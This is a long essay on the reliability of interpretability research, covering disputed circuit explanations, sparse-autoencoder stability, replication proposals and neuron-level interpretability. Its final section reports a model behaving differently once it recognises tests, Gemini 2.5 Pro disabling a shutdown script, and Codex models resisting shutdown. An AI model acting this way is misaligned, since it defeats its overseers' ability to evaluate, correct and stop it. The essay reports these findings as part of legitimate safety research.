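
The third step checks the explanation against the real weights, so a wrong explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.2 seconds on average, while computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds, so the explanation saved some computation.

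On 100 networks trained on S₅, the accuracy guaranteed by Wu and colleagues' explanation was close to 100% for about half and zero for the rest. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the multiplication step as a black box. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so those properties cannot be used to tell which networks Wu and colleagues understand.

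They also repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero. It therefore has no useful cosets, so the networks must be using some other method.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅, where cosets are possible | Accuracy on addition modulo 53, where they are not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
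| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affected both in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had also put some weight on the finding that the loss falls if the hidden neurons output the absolute value of their input instead of replacing negative values with zero. They called this a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict. The same change also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53.

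### What the reviewers missed

Both earlier papers had passed peer review at ICML. In hindsight, a reviewer of the first could have asked how the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and a reviewer of the second could have asked for the interventions to be run on a network that cannot use cosets. Neither request would have needed new methods. But reviewers seldom have time to retrain networks, and Stander and colleagues reported that working out why the two interpretations differed "required extensive effort".

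Lan and colleagues describe the two papers as partly correct but incomparable because of their methods. That seems too generous an assessment of the methods. Both teams used the same task and the same kind of network, and the main problem was that each relied on evidence the other's account could also explain. A third team made progress by finding more structure in the weights and testing the explanations in a way that an incomplete one was likely to fail.

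Even so, the dispute is only partly settled. About half of the networks lack a good explanation. The zero for cosets is weak evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their choices may have been too pessimistic.

### How stable the findings are

Most findings about large models have had less scrutiny than this. The simplest check is to run the same method again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The effect held across three language models and several SAE designs. An older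 design was more consistent across seeds than TopK, which they describe as state of the art, even when equally few features were active.

The other 70% could still be valid, since two SAEs could each find a different and good selection if the model has far more features than the dictionary has room for. But a researcher can't then treat the dictionary as a list of the features the model uses, and a feature's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the features as one useful way of dividing up the activations. A claim about a single important feature should at least hold up in a second training run.

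Searches for circuits have a similar problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a search has to estimate how important each connection is on each input, combine the estimates over a dataset, and then choose which connections to keep. The last two steps can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. For example, if a researcher keeps the top 100 connections and those ranked 90th to 110th have nearly equal scores, a new sample of prompts will change which of them are kept. Importance varied between inputs even when the researchers measured it exactly, which was feasible only for two tasks in GPT-2 small. They counted all connections equally, so the changing circuits could still share a stable core.

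*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates three kinds of variation that call for different responses. First, the circuit can change with a new sample of similar prompts, and a better estimation method substantially reduces this. Second, the circuit can change when researchers reword the prompts, which the paper explains by the model's tendency to use different circuits for different wordings. If so, more data won't make the circuits agree, and researchers should state which wordings their circuit covers. Third, a circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on single examples. According to the paper, this is mostly harmless and results largely from how researchers define the score.

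Organised replication has only just begun. Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention, produces open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. It has also run a summer fellowship for replication work, and some of its most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models.

### The comparison with psychology

Psychology went through a larger version of this in the 2010s. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat 100 published experiments. Nearly all of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only about a third of the repeats did. Psychologists responded with replications run jointly by many laboratories and with preregistration, which means filing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data. Many journals also introduced registered reports, for which they review the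 plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results.

These reforms mainly address small samples and the selective reporting of positive results. Interpretability researchers who can choose among many layers, prompts and dictionary sizes have many opportunities to report selectively, and registered reports would probably help.

They would have helped less in the dispute about S₅. Anyone could retrain the networks with little compute, and Stander and colleagues confirmed some of the main observations but disagreed with the original team about what they meant. It would have been more useful for the two teams to agree in advance on an experiment for which their accounts predicted different results, much as McCann set numerical thresholds before his analysis.

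### Papers, forum posts and lab notes

Interpretability researchers publish much of their work outside journals and conferences. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues colour citations orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* are among the most informal interpretability publications, and readers are supposed to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The October 2026 issue has a short note on the J++ lens, a tool for identifying the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Anthropic reports that the tool revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. The note has no figures, but it links to a longer forum post, the code and an interactive demonstration.

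Informal notes let other researchers try a tool at once instead of waiting months for a conference. They are also an outlet for small results, some of which Anthropic expects never to turn into a paper. But readers depend on the developers' own tests until somebody repeats them, and people who cite a note can easily leave out the request to read it as a casual remark.

One advantage of forums over journals is that criticism appears next to the work. Redwood Research published causal scrubbing on a forum, and Lan and colleagues point to a comment there by someone who had applied the method to the Mary and John circuit. Under that test, the circuit recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original paper's measure had suggested. Few journals would publish such a result on its own.

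But useful criticism of this kind is hard to find later. Lan and colleagues complain that it is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where it may be deleted. They cite an online exchange about SAEs trained on random networks, in which one researcher remarked, "this experiment has been done at least 3 times!"

### A proposal for continuous review

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a system to supplement peer review. It has three parts.

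The first is a public platform for results that don't fit into papers, such as replications, failed attempts and objections to a single graph. Researchers could comment at any time, continue experiments that others had abandoned, and filter the discussion to show only comments from verified experts.

On the same platform, researchers would propose and debate guidelines, each supported by experiments. Lan and colleagues model these guidelines on standards from other fields. MIAME, introduced in 2001, lists the minimum that biologists must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. GRADE is a framework that methodologists and clinicians developed for rating the quality and certainty of medical evidence. Interpretability could use both kinds of standard. Under a rule like MIAME's, researchers would report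 their prompts, random seeds and replacement activations. Readers could then use a scale like GRADE's to judge how much confidence a circuit deserves.

The third part traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. For example, the coset account rests partly on the assumption that the interventions would have turned out differently for another mechanism. After the experiment with addition modulo 53, the system would mark that assumption as doubtful and alert everyone following the claim. AI systems would help trace the links, and software could score how likely each claim is to be true. Lan and colleagues stress that these scores are only suggestions for people to check. The links seem more valuable than the scores, which depend on weights that somebody must choose and could look more precise than they are.

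One objection is that a checklist creates false confidence. Lan and colleagues reply that their guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should count as only one sign of quality among many. The S₅ dispute suggests that the danger is real, because both of the conflicting papers followed one of the sample guidelines, which is to support claims with interventions. Another sample guideline, which is to run the method on a null baseline and check that the result gets worse, would have exposed the weakness in the coset interventions. The value of a checklist therefore depends a great deal on whether it requires researchers to check that their tests could have failed.

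Critics also worry that standards will discourage unusual work. Lan and colleagues answer that the community should drop any guideline nobody can justify with evidence. They also deny that the field is too young to start drafting guidelines.

The harder problem is that researchers get little reward for checking each other's work. Lan and colleagues admit that what they call "cleaning work" brings little prestige and takes time away from new papers. They propose a public profile that credits people for reviews, replications and negative results, as programmers get credit for their contributions on GitHub. This would work only if employers and funders valued the profile, and there is no evidence yet that they would. The platform also needs active users, and Lan and colleagues concede they have not yet recruited any. In the S₅ dispute, checking depended partly on goodwill. Stander and colleagues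 thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### Model Science

In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) blame the incentives of AI research as a whole. Researchers win recognition for a new model that tops a leaderboard and lose interest in the old one, even if millions of people still use it. Biecek and colleagues want a discipline that studies finished models, organised around verifying that a model works as it should, exploring how it works, steering it, and refining it.

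Biecek and colleagues also propose shared catalogues of datasets, models and findings. The website Hugging Face already hosts over a million models but treats them as separate items. A catalogue would record how models are related, such as which were adapted from others, and what researchers had learned about each. Biecek and colleagues compare this to the seed banks and standardised field trials that helped agricultural researchers build on earlier findings. A catalogue would also be a natural place to record whether anyone had tried to replicate a finding and whether they had succeeded.

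The most debatable part of the plan is its emphasis on studying single models in depth. Biecek and colleagues point to neuroscience, where one patient, known as H.M., taught researchers more about memory than averages over many patients had. They add that neuroscientists also came to need group studies to learn how general such findings were. Results from networks trained on S₅ support the need for group studies. Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations a network learns vary with the random seed, and the explanation by Wu and colleagues gave a good guarantee for only about half of their 100 networks. If Wu and colleagues had studied only one network, they might have concluded that their explanation always works or that it never does.

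## The argument that strict standards come too early

Lan and colleagues can only write guidelines for good explanations if researchers roughly agree on what a good explanation is. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) saw no such agreement. Their team at OpenAI was studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They thought Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm fit interpretability very well, because researchers had not settled what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results.

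Olah and colleagues thought interpretability research should make testable claims even at an early stage. They proposed modeling the field on natural science instead of adopting the benchmark or user studies that other researchers wanted. Researchers would treat a network rather like an organism and make claims about it that could turn out to be false. Because claims about a whole network are hard to get right, Olah and colleagues wanted to start with circuits of a few neurons. They wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

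Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves, for which they offered seven kinds of evidence. They generated images and collected photographs that strongly activate the neurons, and drew artificial curves of many shapes. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually faded as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They also worked out the algorithm from the weights, checked that later neurons use the curve detectors as expected, and set weights by hand to imitate them. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a set of artificial curve neurons, built from scratch, whose activations approximate those of the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations. A badly wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

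### Numbers that measure the wrong thing

In Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn gave a fuller argument for patience. They wrote that young sciences often start with observations that nobody can yet measure. Biologists discovered cells by looking through microscopes, many decades before anyone counted white blood cells to help treat cancer. Most researchers learn which quantities to measure by training in mature fields, but those habits can mislead them in interpretability, where even the idea that a network has "features" is open to dispute.

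They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spread and correlation (about 0.82). Someone who saw only these statistics could not tell the datasets apart, but on a graph, one is a loose line, one is a smooth curve, one is a straight line with a stray point, and one is a vertical column with a single point far to the right.

A single number is most useful for deciding between a few known hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and an experiment designed to choose among the listed sources would not have identified them. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are often in this position and need to find out which hypotheses to consider.

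They are especially critical of papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with great care. That care would be better spent checking whether the metric tracks the property, which is the doubtful part. They had made this mistake themselves. When their team tried a new penalty in training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised the statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

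A popular score for SAEs had a similar flaw. Researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and reported

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss with those activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 10, the score is 7.7/8, or about 96%, which sounds excellent. But zeroing a layer can ruin a model, and then even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda found this plausible, though he warned that the conversion to computing power is difficult.

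Bushnaq found the flaw by choosing a better metric, without inspecting any features. So Olah and Jermyn are right that early metrics mislead people, but looking at examples is only one way to discover that a metric is misleading.

### Trusting what one sees

Olah and Jermyn's own test for a qualitative result is whether it shows what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that is too intricate to be noise and can only have come from the object under study. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells would pass even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. The weights between curve detectors also pass because they are so regular. But they also warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work. For instance, they exclude some saliency maps because most of their structure comes from the input photograph.

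Looking for a signal of structure is roughly a null test done by eye. It works when people can rule out every other source of a pattern, and they are not always good at this. Many people found saliency maps convincing until Adebayo and colleagues tried the methods on random networks. Even a genuine signal shows only that there is something to explain. Olah and Jermyn say people could still argue over how to interpret the curve weights.

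The historian and philosopher of science Friedrich Steinle uses the term "exploratory experimentation" for how researchers work when they lack the right concepts. They vary many conditions systematically, find out which ones matter, and revise their categories until they can state a regularity. One of his cases is Charles Dufay, who studied electricity in the 1730s. Dufay found that electrified resin attracted a piece of gold leaf that an electrified glass tube repelled, though he had expected the resin to repel it too. He then sorted materials into two groups and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, a distinction that a contest to build the strongest electrical attractor would not have required.

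Dufay's work was exploratory but careful. He repeated the experiment with many materials, and the idea of two electricities implied how a new material should affect the gold leaf.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists tested thermometers before they had a reliable one to compare them with. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a scientist needs to know the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer that someone has already checked. According to Chang, scientists solved this problem by starting with a standard they knew to be imperfect. They first trusted instruments that mostly agreed with the sensations of hot and cold, and later used the instruments to correct those sensations. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a test that did not need a theory of heat, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury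 thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely.

Chang's history counts against waiting for the right concepts before measuring, because scientists improved the concept of temperature partly by using bad thermometers. It counts equally against fixing a standard permanently. Regnault's requirement also has a close equivalent in interpretability. When Chanin scored the same SAE several times and got noticeably different results, he learned that the metric was unreliable without knowing what a true feature is.

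### What can wait

Good evidence supports one claim in this argument, that early metrics can fix the wrong concepts in place. This is a reason not to make papers compete on a score, since researchers who work towards a benchmark may stop asking whether it measures anything important.

The argument about metrics does not support the other claim, that researchers can postpone rigour. A researcher can rerun an analysis with a new random seed, try it on an untrained network, or test a feature's label on fresh text without any agreement about what features are. These checks take little effort for many methods, and they are most useful when researchers have little theory to help them avoid mistakes.

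Méloux and colleagues accept much of the case for exploration, since they exempt exploratory work from their reporting requirements. Lan and colleagues argue that the field has enough experience to begin writing standards. That seems right for controls, because researchers have seen the same artefacts several times. It is less convincing for measures of how good a feature or circuit is, because researchers still disagree about them.

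The exemption has a gap, however, because other researchers can build on a finding as though someone had confirmed it, even when the original paper honestly called it speculative. The authors have done nothing wrong, and nobody in particular is responsible for checking the finding later. Something like this seems to have happened with superposition.

### One circuit, read two ways

Olah and colleagues presented evidence that neurons mix unrelated things, including a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these had something in common, because images generated to activate the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and no subtle shared feature.

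The other was a circuit. One layer contained a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, this neuron connected to several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs, rather than to another car detector. Olah and colleagues inferred that this arrangement saved space. They reasoned that as long as a picture rarely contains both a car and a dog, the same neurons can represent both, and later layers can still distinguish them. They called this superposition.

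"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" labels its general claims about networks as speculative and compares them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong. Schwann's example also shows why the paper defends stating a bold claim early, since a vague one would have given later researchers less to correct.

If networks store unrelated features in the same neurons, studying neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand them. This argument was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

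In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew this interpretation of the circuit, which he had found with Olah in 2019. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. According to him, no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car, so nothing was hidden there. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation. It was the only circuit of this kind that the team showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

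He also now thinks the late layers of InceptionV1 looked tangled because of faults in the network's design, made worse by weak interpretability tools. When he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the best test in the essay because the two theories predict different results. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron, the small versions should contain more such neurons. Cammarata reports that the small versions' neurons were just less specific, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. But this result depends on his judgement of which concepts belong together, and it comes from image classifiers, which may need far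 fewer concepts than language models do.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's most quoted figures are about language models. They come from three measurements with little in common.

| Year | What researchers studied | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | A one-layer language model, at Anthropic | Rating of each neuron from 0 to 14 | Median neuron scored 0 |
| 2023 | A language model, at OpenAI | Share of neurons interpretable on the most generous automated measure | About 1.7% |
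| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, at Goodfire | Share of "neuron poles" with one main job | Roughly 90% |

A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these poles separately. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary. The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects better tools, different models and a different definition of success, so it does not show how much neurons have changed. Running the new tools on the 2023 models would help separate these factors.

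Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how far down he looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what he counts as one thing. For example, one neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, but its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. The tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron. It only looked at earlier words, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". When he considers only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

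He is "somewhat against trying to standardize things across all neurons" and thinks researchers should respect each neuron's own range of activations. He does not consider a single score very important and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. His position is very close to Olah and Jermyn's. The Titanic neuron supports it, because a standard tool got the neuron wrong and a person who looked more closely found out why.

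But a researcher who chooses the threshold for each neuron after looking at it can make many neurons appear to have a single function. Cammarata's idea of recursive generalisation adds to this risk. He thinks neurons grow offshoots during training, as when one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The last step makes sense once explained, but a clever person can link almost any two phrases. One control would be to mix in false neurons, made by combining passages from two real ones, and see how often the same people or tools find a single function for them. The hypothesis would also be more convincing if researchers predicted a neuron's next offshoot before looking for it.

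### Tests of the new claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) took the claim some way towards this. It began with three ways neurons could have been the wrong thing to study: they might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might be strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active.

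The researchers then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each word. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero on each run raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active on a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

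The claim could have failed these tests, but some are easier than they sound. A description need not be precise to distinguish a passage about ships from random text, and a harder test would use passages about trains or harbours. A 2.9% rise in loss may also correspond to more lost ability than one would expect, for the reason Bushnaq gave. Comparison with random directions is important too, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that they look about as coherent as neurons. Tigges and colleagues included some random directions as baselines. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

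*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

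Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases, but a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

The John neuron supports the argument that early metrics entrench the wrong concepts. The 2023 automated measure scored descriptions of what activates a neuron. If a neuron's function is clearer from its output, a low score partly reflects the researchers' decision to study what activates it. Many people nevertheless took low scores as evidence about the neurons themselves.

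### The evidence that remains

Superposition does not depend on the car circuit alone. Toy networks provide the most direct evidence that it can happen, because their designers know the true features. Such a network can learn to store five features in two dimensions by pointing them in five directions, 72 degrees apart. If h is the sum of the directions for the active features and vᵢ is the direction for feature i, the network can read that feature as

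max(0, vᵢ·h − 0.31)

When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The subtraction cancels its overlap with its two neighbours (cos 72° ≈ 0.31), and the other two readings would be negative, so they become zero. The network therefore recovers the right feature. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their readings fall to zero, and the only positive reading is for feature 2, which is absent. The scheme works well when features seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cars and dogs.

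Large models need some overlap of this kind in the residual stream. GPT-2 small represents each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as a vector with 768 entries, and at most 768 directions in that space can be perpendicular to each other. Cammarata's evidence is about the neurons in MLP layers, so both claims could be right.

Researchers also had other reasons to give up on single neurons. Shone and Dunlap list studies which found that neurons are active on unrelated inputs, that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their own experiments partly confirm the last finding, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a network can spread a fact over many neurons without mixing it with unrelated concepts.

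This narrows the dispute considerably. The idea that networks store features in overlapping directions is still well supported, but the idea that they group features arbitrarily within a neuron, making it impossible to study the neuron directly, now looks much weaker than it did in 2023. SAEs may still be useful if the important units turn out to be combinations of neurons.

### The reaction

Cammarata's essay drew both high praise and sharp criticism, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and he thought the essay would give the public too optimistic a view of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found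 the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) described the field as split.

Potts commented before Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published their experiments, and "hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim about neurons. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and the 90% both depend on how one counts understanding, but they are compatible, since someone could label every part in an engine and still not know how it works. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

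The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also criticises the choice of texts. It argues that safety researchers mainly want to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not help them. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple baseline test of whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. These tests would be fairly easy to run and could produce evidence against the neuron view.

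Goodfire has a commercial interest in this research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a good reason for outsiders to replicate the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

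### Why the correction took six years

If Cammarata is right, the mistaken reading of the car circuit lasted more than six years after its publication in March 2020, although Olah and colleagues had already described a way to catch it. One of their seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors was that later neurons use them as expected. They gave no such evidence for the car circuit. They wrote that the network could recover the dog feature in a later layer but did not show a later neuron doing so. Neither this check nor looking for a second example required a benchmark or agreement about concepts.

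Cammarata arrived at the correction by spending months studying neurons and watching them develop during training. Most scores used for SAEs would not have led him there, because they compare SAEs with one another on the assumption that the network needs untangling. Shared tests did provide a hint, since Mueller and colleagues had found in 2025 that SAE features were no better than raw neurons for locating a model's variables. That result suggested a problem with either SAEs or the reasons for using them, but it didn't identify the problem.

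In 2020, the discoverers of the neuron for cats and cars looked at the images that activate it and saw no common feature. Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor*. The original mistake also came from looking closely, which is a reason not to accept the new reading too quickly. Artificial drawings could help settle this, as they did for the curve detectors. If he is right, a plain V with no fur or metal should activate the neuron, and a car front without the V should activate it much less.

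## Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Since 2025, several leading interpretability researchers have argued that the field should judge explanations by whether they help with a real task. An engineer who wants to stop a model from misbehaving, for example, may not care whether one of its neurons detects a V shape or a mixture of cats and cars. Usefulness is an external test that an explanation can clearly fail. It also requires much less than a full account of the network, which was the field's original goal.

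### An MRI for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared that goal to an MRI machine that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a new model for deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks, correct what they found with further training, and scan it again. They need to look inside because a deceptive model can't be judged reliably by its behaviour, and Amodei likened testing for deceit from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists.

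He said Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that a true MRI for AI would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but worried that this might be too late.

Amodei admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Even with a complete list of concepts and circuits, researchers would still have to work out how to use it. As a first step, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

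### A prediction about harmful prompts

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The team looked for a task that other people cared about and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot.

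They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it may learn coincidences in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the prompts change.

The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and surrounded other harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as counting its words. Another 3,850 prompts tested the probes on unfamiliar material from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

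The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and classified new prompts of the familiar kinds almost perfectly, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

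Another comparison helps explain the result. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that was useful mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked only because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one didn't. The team removed this flaw before the main comparison. Removing it also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

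### What the failure counts against

Smith and colleagues could not say which of their assumptions had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed or blurred the right concepts. Or the SAEs may have represented the coincidences as cleanly as the real signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favour the signal. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe.

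Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and this could be false even if SAEs decomposed a model's activations perfectly. He thought a fairer test would let a person exclude irrelevant features after reading their labels. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the labellers'. Predicting whether the model will refuse a prompt would avoid this problem, because the model's behaviour determines the right answer.

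One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had not based its decision on this experiment alone. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, and their known defects included missing features. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The researcher argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find a good use for them.

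This is a sound argument about how researchers should spend their time, and the team moved most of its effort away from SAEs. The argument is weaker evidence about whether SAE features correspond to anything in the model, since an accurate description of a model can be useless for a particular task.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

In December 2025, the DeepMind team turned this experience into a general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda once hoped to do this but now thinks the most ambitious version of that goal is probably dead, according to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him.

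Under the new policy, a project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Because the goal usually concerns future models, researchers choose a proxy task they can measure on current models. If success at the task wouldn't convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, they should choose another.

Their main example is a problem that Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between their activations as a direction v for "this is a test". They then subtracted some multiple α of it while the model was running:

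h′ = h − αv

With this change, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this one pair of prompts, despite all the research that had gone into them. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress the same behavior in a current model.

Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals. They had studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would stop this, and the model always complied once the prompt stated that shutting down took priority. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models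 occasionally resisted shutdown even with such a prompt, so confusion about priority does not explain the behaviour in every model.

Nanda and colleagues count a prediction like this as a proxy task. Many of their tasks are therefore ordinary hypothesis tests whose outcomes must also mean something to people outside interpretability. "Steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" meets this requirement, unlike "this SAE feature is causally meaningful."

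Researchers can still explore, but with a time limit. A researcher picks a promising setting, follows their curiosity for about two weeks, and then looks for a task to validate what they found. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two before the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the chatbot's persona. They only then thought of an objective test, which was whether strengthening this direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

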